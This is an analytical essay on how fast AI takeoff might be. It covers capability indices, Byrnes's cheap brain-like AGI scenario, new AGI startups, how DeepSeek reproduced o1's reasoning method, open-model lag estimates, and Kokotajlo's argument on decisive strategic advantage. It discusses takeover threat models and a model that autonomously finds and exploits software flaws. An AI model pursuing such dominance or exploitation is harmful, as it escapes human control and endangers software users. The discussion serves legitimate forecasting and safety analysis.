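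The speed of revenue growth is more informative. Combined revenue rose more than fivefold in a year, and at the latest quarter's slower pace it would still rise almost fivefold over the next year. If AI's output kept growing fivefold every year until it exceeded everything people produce, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test, even without a sudden jump. Few businesses sustain such growth for long, and revenue is only a rough guide to output, but the takeoff could still be faster than gradualists expect even if they are right that it will be continuous.

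### How smooth the progress has been

Revenue depends on prices, marketing and release dates, so it's a poor guide to whether the underlying ability jumps. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

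Here, a is how sharply scores on that test rise as models improve. Epoch fits these numbers to the results of many models on many tests, then rescales C so that it is 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025).

The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, compared with 169 for the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, and part of it was expected because some time had passed since GPT-6 Astra came out. The gain was much smaller than the jumps of ten years or more that AI Impacts counted in other technologies.

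In December 2025, Epoch found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. This acceleration did not put any one model far ahead of the last.

Anthropic did not stay ahead for long either. On November 17, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. By then, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had public models near the top, and the best Chinese developers were some months behind. The simple model of competition described earlier predicts that three independent projects would have an average gap of two and a half years between the first success and the second. The real gaps are far shorter because these companies are not independent. Their lack of independence also makes them likely to share blind spots, as they did before Chinchilla.

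The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures something closer to economic impact. It is the percentage of real freelance projects, in fields such as animation and architecture, that an AI agent completes at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

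If scores follow a curve like Epoch's, steady progress in capability multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure), not the percentage, by the same factor each month. The odds rose from 1/39 to about 0.7 in a little over a year, a 27-fold increase, or a doubling about every two and a half months. The near doubling of the score between one release and the next, from 21% to 41.3%, multiplied the odds by about 2.6. That is between three and four months of progress at this pace, close to the answer from the Epoch index.

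Three points can't establish the shape of a curve, and Epoch's formula may not fit freelance work. But the calculation shows how a smooth rise in ability can produce a steep rise in usefulness. A system about four months behind could do half as many of the projects. That makes it much less useful than the "almost as useful" system in Christiano's second premise, but the gap is still far smaller than the one between a chimpanzee and a human.

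Both measures cover only models that companies have chosen to release or test publicly, and they may have better ones that they use themselves.

### A jump off to one side

Some gradualists estimate how strongly AI revenue counts against a fast takeoff. They suppose that a fast-takeoff proponent has no idea how much general-purpose AI will earn before takeoff, and so gives equal probability to each of the six tenfold ranges between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. The industry earns about $100 billion a year, so it has passed through four of these ranges without a takeoff, while a gradualist would have expected it to pass through all six. This evidence favors the gradualist by three to one. It would lower the probability of a fast takeoff from one in three, which is about what Christiano once gave it, to one in seven.

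Fast-takeoff proponents reply that they never made this forecast. Someone who thinks that AGI will come from a different kind of AI has no special reason to expect language models to earn little. This is a fair objection to the three-to-one figure. But language models would still count against the theory if they transformed the economy before anyone built AGI in the proponents' sense, because the world would then have had the early warning that gradualists predicted, whatever came afterwards.

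In the 2021 exchange, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky should be surprised if AI had a massive economic impact without any sign of what Yudkowsky called "the real core of generality". Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised, because developers might make a lot of progress in areas where AI could practice against itself or learn from huge collections of data. Coding fits that description well, since a program can check millions of attempts automatically.

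The boom is also compatible with Yudkowsky's suggestion that the decisive system might be "a weird prototype off to one side" of the heavily funded research. Such a system might do well on less popular tasks, and improve much faster on them as it grew, without doing much better on the tasks that people were already measuring. Neither the Epoch index nor the companies' accounts would give much warning of it. Judging how likely it is requires looking at who is working outside the main path, how much money they have, and whether anyone is close behind them.

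## Laboratories and researchers pursuing other routes to AGI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make future AI safe, thinks that a very cheap route to AGI exists and that hardly anyone is pursuing it. He made the case in a 2025 essay, *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*, which describes a small group with little hardware building superintelligence in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. He estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expected large language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks these models never will. He assumes this in the essay without defending it, and works out what would follow.

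### An undiscovered algorithm

The human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and thinks it accounts for most of human intelligence. The instructions for building the whole brain must fit into a fairly small genome, yet people with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. An AI that worked the same way wouldn't need separate engineering for each industry. A copy that had to design machine parts or control an unfamiliar robot would work out how, as a person does.

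Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and none has led to a simulation with practical uses. Byrnes takes this as proof that something important about learning remains undiscovered. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that neuroscience would find the brain's core algorithm, if there is one, in the next five or ten years, because the field is old and hasn't found it yet. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years.

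Byrnes also considers Christiano's objection that somebody would already have found a much better kind of AI. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier, but he lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Another of his examples is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He doubted that billions of dollars would necessarily have produced a proof. That example is weaker now, because the hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI, on which companies had by then spent hundreds of billions of dollars, though not for work on number theory.

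### Little computing power and little revenue

Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind, thinking at human speed, would need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card, even for training. He expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computing used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². Ten Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, could do that in 23 days at full speed. At $3 per chip per hour, that would cost about $17,000.

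The estimate depends on Byrnes's views about which computations the brain performs, and few people share them. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once they knew the method, and governments would gain little by watching the largest data centers.

He expects the early versions to earn almost nothing. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, which gives them much human knowledge from the start. A brain-like AI would have to build its own understanding, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games without human examples. Few people would buy it or take notice of it until it could do something that language models can't, and that stage lasts longer as language models improve.

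Its developers would also have little reason to sell it. Training would be so cheap that they wouldn't need revenue to buy more chips, and engineers could spend their time making the next version much better instead of preparing a product for release. Byrnes allows that the system might be profitable in some niche, perhaps robotics. But he thinks superintelligence may arrive while the developers are still testing the system and haven't yet used it much themselves.

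### A passage of two years or less

Byrnes expects most of the research to happen before the new kind of AI does anything that looks like a step towards AGI. After that, he expects superintelligence to take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that *AI 2027* forecasts for the same gap. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, and fifty people could do it in about seven months. In calendar time, he estimates zero to two years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that passes both points in the same week.

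One reason is that developers could improve a human-level system of this kind in obvious ways, by giving it more neurons, running it faster, and making copies that share what they learn. Christiano's side would answer that developers would use these advantages earlier, to make up for weaknesses in a system still below human level. Byrnes replies that progress is slow only if some obstacle slows it down. The obstacle would have to let the AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one that would.

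Self-improving AI plays only a minor part in this account. Byrnes expects the recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula to be low, so progress would be fast even without more effort. By the time an AI was excellent at AI research, it would already be excellent at most other things. Byrnes therefore expects a discontinuity and a short takeoff, with no four-year doubling of world output beforehand.

### Weaker versions and shortcuts

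Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the main reply in the essay's comments. He expects people to build incomplete versions of the new method first and combine them with language models, which would blend it into existing trends. He also expects the first workable versions to be inefficient. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a far larger cluster of chips to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

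A simple core idea doesn't guarantee quick development either. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet today's models took years of research to develop.

His evidence from games is about how long AI takes to pass through the range of human ability. Chess programs first entered human tournaments in 1967 and beat the world champion in 1997. Chess and Go programs also got fairly close to the best humans by imitating people's moves or using human-written rules of thumb.

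AlphaGo Zero went much faster. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, it rose from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best. From such results, Greenblatt estimates that ten times the computing power raised its ability by two to four standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely human players differ. He puts a skilled player two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5. If s is the gain from each tenfold increase, then

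extra computing power needed = 10^(5.5/s)

He rounds the result for Go to between 30 and 300 times as much. For AI at the level of top humans, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations, for which the formula gives nearly 40,000 times as much.

Even needing 40,000 times as many chips wouldn't guarantee a long wait. If Byrnes is right that ten chips are enough for a human-level system, the total would be 400,000, and the largest AI companies already have more than that. The growth would take years only if the first human-level system needed a large share of the world's chips. So the two men's disagreement about speed depends heavily on how inefficient the first working version is.

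They also disagree about imitation. Byrnes argues that copying people would hinder a brain-like AI. A person who hears a sentence that makes no sense asks what it means, whereas a language model in training learns to produce the same sentence in the same context. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from what others say and do, and that developers would find some way to use human data even if the brain doesn't use it that way.

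Byrnes then offered his own comparison with Go, in which language models resemble the older programs and the new kind of AI resembles AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this concedes a lot, because it implies that language models will automate a substantial part of human work before the new method overtakes them, and that the new method will need a year or two and enormous computing resources to do so. The jump would still be large, but it would start from a much higher point and would not come from a small project with few resources.

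Another commenter argued against Byrnes that natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at once, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there were twenty such parts, an AI with a few of them might be useful long before researchers found the rest. A third commenter compared studying the brain to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but somebody who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who study a finished brain are more like the person copying the engine, so the brain's gradual evolution doesn't show that they will rediscover its algorithm gradually.

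### If the large laboratories switch

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even a fundamentally new method might not disturb the trend. He estimates its arrival with a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which assumes that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If the last comparable advance came t years ago, then

chance that the next comes within s years = s / (t + s)

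The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old. That gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

Alexander thinks developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building up computing power. They could now quickly apply that power to a new method. He expects them to turn to new methods only if language models stop improving, and he expects progress to then continue from the same point at the same rate.

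The data centers could just as easily make the jump larger. If a new method got the same results with a thousandth of the computing power, a laboratory that ran it on all its existing chips would gain as much as it would from a thousandfold expansion. Alexander's smooth continuation requires the new method to start out only about as good as the one it replaces. It also requires the large laboratories to recognize the method in time, but several people who helped create modern AI have left those laboratories to work on something else.

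### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI. SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and planned to release nothing before then.

Sutskever thinks the current approach is reaching its limits. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes a November 2025 interview in which he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said that more data and chips would still help, but that the field was returning to research because models generalize much worse than people do. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that he favors a learning mechanism closer to the brain's. This partly resembles Byrnes's view, but SSI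 has published no research that would let anyone compare the two.

FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) counts three funding rounds for Safe Superintelligence (SSI): $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) notes that neither company disclosed the size of the last investment, so the $8 billion total depends on unofficial reports. SSI has about 50 employees, so it has raised about $160 million per employee.

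SSI announced in July that its research was now "worth scaling" and that Nvidia's money would increase its computing power tenfold within a year. SSI is therefore a poor example of Byrnes's basement scenario, because its founders may have a new method but evidently think it needs a lot of chips.

Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said that the company would release its first model in August. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) relayed speculation that the model could keep learning as it read, which today's models can't do once training ends. Nothing had appeared by November 25. FutureSearch estimates a 3% chance that SSI releases or announces anything in 2026, and a 40% chance that it shows the public nothing through 2028.

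The original plan may change. Globes reports that some investors are thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. Sutskever has also softened his position, saying that even a straight shot to superintelligence would involve a gradual release. But he could release a finished system gradually without first selling weaker ones.

### LeCun, Silver and smaller ventures

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026. LeCun argues that a system trained mainly to predict words won't understand the physical world. He wants to train models on video and other sensory data to predict a simplified description of what happens next instead of every pixel. An AI could then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that the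 company would begin with basic research and that commercial uses might take years.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London and also raised about $1 billion in early 2026. His method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the results. In a 2025 essay, Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI trained on human data can't go far beyond what people already know, and that further progress would have to come from AI's own experience. Byrnes gives a similar reason for expecting brain-like AI to do poorly at first and then pass human level with little extra work.

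Some companies started by famous researchers do release products. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, made its first general release in July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*).

Some of the more unusual research has had far less money, so a list of billion-dollar startups would leave it out. John Carmack, a video-game programmer, started Keen Technologies with $20 million in 2022 to look for AGI outside the mainstream, and Sutton joined him the next year. The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit organization, builds learning systems based on a theory of the cortex and publishes its code. Byrnes thinks the work of researchers like these, who test small models and post the results online, is on the path to AGI.

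### What patient money changes

SSI, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have together raised about $10 billion, less than OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend $10 billion on data centers and other equipment about every five days. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ several thousand people, compared with SSI's 50. The three companies' money would hardly matter on the main path, but it could matter a great deal on a neglected one. If earlier researchers had spent $100 million on an approach, another $1 billion would bring the total to 11 times that amount.

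This partly supports the gradualist view. Christiano believed that large returns attract people, and investors are now funding researchers who reject the dominant method, years before any revenue. An idea as valuable as the one Byrnes describes is less likely to go unnoticed now than in 2015.

But competition between three companies on different routes doesn't shorten the leader's lead. If LeCun's method works and Silver's doesn't, Silver's company is no closer behind than any other laboratory that has to start again. Pursuing more routes also makes it more likely that one of them succeeds unexpectedly. If each of the three companies had a 5% chance of reaching AGI first, the chance that one of them did would be 15%.

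SSI's funding also weakens Christiano's argument that somebody will always build and sell the slightly worse version. SSI set out to forgo the profit from selling weaker versions, and its investors funded it on those terms. A rival on the same technical route might still sell them, but SSI may have no such rival.

How long a company can keep its research secret depends on what its method costs. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 0.25 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, a common industry estimate that includes the chips, that would cost $12.5 billion, more than SSI has raised so far. It would have to persuade investors again, presumably by showing them results. Nvidia, which supplies most of SSI's competitors, reportedly saw some of SSI's confidential research before investing. A company with an expensive method therefore has to share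 its secrets with people who have other interests, which a company whose method runs on ten chips can avoid.

Competitors could follow quickly once they knew that a cheap method worked, but that would not make the takeoff gradual. Byrnes expects the takeoff to be even sharper if news of the method spreads, because thousands of groups could then make the same jump. The first group's lead might last only weeks, and everyone else would still have had no weaker version to learn from.

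## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The best-documented recent case suggests that a few weeks would be a short time for a secret to last. In 2024 OpenAI found a valuable new training method and withheld most of the details. Just over four months later, DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, published a similar method.

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. It was the first widely available reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the full version of o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, averaged 12%.

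OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve o1's chain of thought. It also published two graphs showing that accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for this training, and rose as o1 spent longer on each problem. The announcement included complete chains of thought for several sample problems.

OpenAI did not describe o1's learning algorithm, training problems or size, or how much computing power it used. It also showed users only a summary of each chain of thought. Its reasons included wanting the option of monitoring the model's unedited reasoning and "competitive advantage". The programmer Simon Willison took the second reason to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on o1's reasoning (*Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*).

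### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024 and released the finished model, R1, on January 20, 2025. That was 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. Anyone could download R1's weights (its parameters), and DeepSeek explained how it had trained them.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned without any human examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a simple program gave each answer a reward r, mainly for being correct. The training then compared each answer with the other 15:

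advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the model gets all 16 right or all 16 wrong, it learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on a model that can already solve some of the problems, and DeepSeek had such a model.

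R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew much longer without it being told to write more. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and further training on general tasks. DeepSeek did not release its training data. A revised paper, published in Nature in September 2025, put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek had also spent about $6 million on the language model that R1 was built on.

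### How close the copy was

The table compares R1 with two versions of o1. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from China, so it used OpenAI's own o1 scores, which may have been measured under different test conditions.

| Test | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
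| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

In mathematics and programming contests, R1 roughly matched a version of o1 released only about a month earlier. In science it was slightly behind o1-preview, and it had much less factual knowledge. DeepSeek had best reproduced OpenAI's work in areas where a program can check the answer, which is where reinforcement learning helps most.

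A broader comparison gives a longer delay. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran models on a set of tests typical of the period and found that R1 was 12 points behind o1-preview. DeepSeek closed that gap with a revised R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out. The revised R1 scores 142.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the December version of o1 scores 142.8, a difference well within the margin of error.

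All these delays are measured from the day OpenAI released the product. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve simple mathematics problems, and later reported that the project had become the company's work on reasoning. If that work led to o1, OpenAI had at least the beginnings of the method for 14 months before DeepSeek published R1. For the first ten of those months, competitors had no product to study.

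### How the method got out

DeepSeek may not have needed much help. It had published the core of its learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to think. Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a similar method in the same week that R1 came out.

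Once OpenAI had announced o1, other companies knew that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that the results kept improving with more computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put much more effort into doing it. OpenAI couldn't sell o1 without revealing that the method worked, which may have been the most valuable part of the secret.

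Training on a rival's outputs is another way to catch up. In January 2025, media outlets reported that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing this. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its Nature paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he couldn't completely rule out copying, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without it.

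R1 shows how much developers can gain by training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek used about 800,000 of R1's outputs to train smaller models from other companies, without any reinforcement learning. The best of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, compared with R1's 79.8%. Epoch AI estimates that such training takes about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. It notes that MiniMax, a Chinese company that Anthropic has accused of copying from its Claude models, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning therefore probably slowed its rivals.

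There is no public evidence that staff moves or theft contributed to R1, though both happen in the industry. Researchers often change employers and take what they know with them. The New York Times reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing hundreds of files about the company's AI chips and data centers. But published research, OpenAI's announcement and a strong model to start from are enough to explain how DeepSeek caught up quickly.

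### How far behind the followers are

One case can't show how long such leads usually last, but several groups have estimated this for language models in general, mostly by comparing the best models overall with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a series of estimates based on its index. Digital Today reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used nine tests in five areas to evaluate DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which are private so that developers can't train for them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives the British government's estimate for hacking ability.

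| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and best models since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and best models in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
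| British government, August 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 6–7 months |

Much of the variation comes from how researchers define catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no model had been significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the samples. That lenient rule gives a lag of four months, while requiring a strictly higher score gives six.

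The gap in scores supports the longer figure. It averaged 8 points on the index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At the usual pace of about 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, with an interval of six months to a little over nine.

Even these figures may be too low. Epoch AI warns that leading companies don't always release their best models, and that open-weight models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily work. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish (scaling01, 2026, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

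It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models caught up about twice as fast in each new era. But their latest catch-up time depends on which model began the newest era. It is 4.8 months if that model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and six months if it was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Six months is only about 30% shorter than the eight and a half months for o1-preview.

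These lags also have causes other than secrecy. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined. Even a company that learned a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. A total lag of four to eight months would then leave one to five months for working out the method. Followers with as much computing power as the leader can catch up much faster, as OpenAI did when it tied with Anthropic within eight days in November 2026.

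### Less publication

The leading American laboratories now publish less about how they build their models. In 2020 OpenAI gave the size of GPT-3 and the mix of text it was trained on. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, the company gave neither, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on research papers it considered strategically important to generative AI.

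The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the project also changed its questions and some of the companies it covered.

R1, by contrast, encouraged openness. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that it may have inspired almost all of the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba has since leaned towards closed releases, while Meta has wavered.

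A method stays secret only if everyone who discovers it keeps quiet. If five laboratories rediscover it and each has a 30% chance of publishing, the chance that none of them publishes is only 17%. OpenAI could withhold its own method but couldn't stop DeepSeek from publishing an equivalent one.

### What leaks do to a lead

Copying was central to Hanson's case in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He expected AI projects to trade improvements and copy each other's, as companies in other industries do, and he thought projects that shared would outgrow those that worked alone. Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems with different designs could make much use of each other's parts. Language models have turned out to be similar enough that methods, and even outputs, transfer easily between them.

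As with the atomic pile, competition from copiers shortens the time in which only one company benefits from the first jump, though it doesn't make the jump smaller. This shorter lead makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could dominate even in a slow takeoff, by which he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead had probably been enough to take over the world. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, so a project that started with one and kept it for a few years could dominate everyone else.

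In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later explains that in this argument he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone finds ideas faster, a follower needs less time to reach the number the leader already has.

Suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, of which 90 are public and 10 are its own secrets. A follower gains only the 90 public ones. If the leader is three years ahead, it has 270 more ideas than the follower. Now suppose progress becomes ten times faster. The table shows the position a year later, depending on who benefits from the speedup.

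| | Leader's new ideas per year | Follower's new ideas per year | Leader's extra ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before progress speeds up | 100 | 90 | 270 | 3 years |
| One year later, if everyone speeds up | 1,000 | 900 | 370 | 5 months |
| One year later, if only the leader speeds up | 1,000 | 90 | 1,180 | 13 years |

If everyone speeds up, the leader has more extra ideas than before, but the follower could gain that many in five months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 2,700 extra ideas, which would take 24 years to accumulate at 100 a year. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

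The result is different if every project keeps all its ideas secret. If each project's ideas double every year, a leader with 800 ideas is three years ahead of a follower with 100. A year later they have 1,600 and 200, and the lead is still three years. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

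The lead gets longer if the leader also doesn't share whatever is speeding up its research, as in the last row of the table. Public ideas then make up only 9% of its progress instead of 90%. However, the leader gives up the income from selling its innovations, and competitors that do sell theirs may overtake it.

The 13-year lead also assumes that the secret never leaks. If it leaked after 130 days, as o1's method more or less did, a leader working ten times as fast would have made 3.6 years of progress at the old rate, far less than the 30 years Kokotajlo thought necessary. But a leader working 100 times as fast would have made 36 years of progress in the same 130 days. So how long a secret lasts matters more as research speeds up.

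A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that spying, gossip and job changes may not speed up along with the technology, because they depend on people. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would outweigh the effect of shared progress. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

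Christiano found this plausible for a major country but not for a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to defeat a government in a war, because it might gain control through lobbying and activism. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that technological superiority would let even the first country to build AGI completely dominate the rest. Kokotajlo's calculation also depends on his 30-year figure, which is a judgment about history.

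### Bostrom on openness

In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom considered the same trade-off for a laboratory deciding what to publish. He argued that sharing scientific results and source code speeds up the field because fewer people have to repeat others' work. Sharing also brings competitors closer together. More openness should therefore shorten a takeoff in calendar time and make it less likely that one project gets far ahead.

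He worried that a narrow lead would compromise safety. A developer six months ahead can spend up to six months testing its system and stay ahead, but one a week ahead has almost no time for testing. If the race is close when advanced AI arrives, the winner may be whoever skips the safety measures that cause delay or make the system less capable.

Bostrom favored sharing safety methods and goals, but thought that sharing source code and scientific results, and possibly information about capabilities, could make the race more dangerous. A laboratory can follow this advice only in part, because competitors learn that a new kind of model works when the laboratory sells it, as they did when OpenAI released o1.

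## Models that laboratories keep for internal use

A laboratory can keep its best model for internal use instead of selling it. Its staff can use the model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next one. Rivals and the public can only guess how capable the model is.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in test scores over the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Early results had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behavior before letting employees use it widely. In later tests, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. On April 7, Anthropic released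 it only to organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

The public got a comparable model on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but it has extra filters that block requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, or pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. One filter covers work on building frontier AI, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. The *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that Anthropic didn't want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic's own researchers were already using Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work.

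In August Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, which it called only Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

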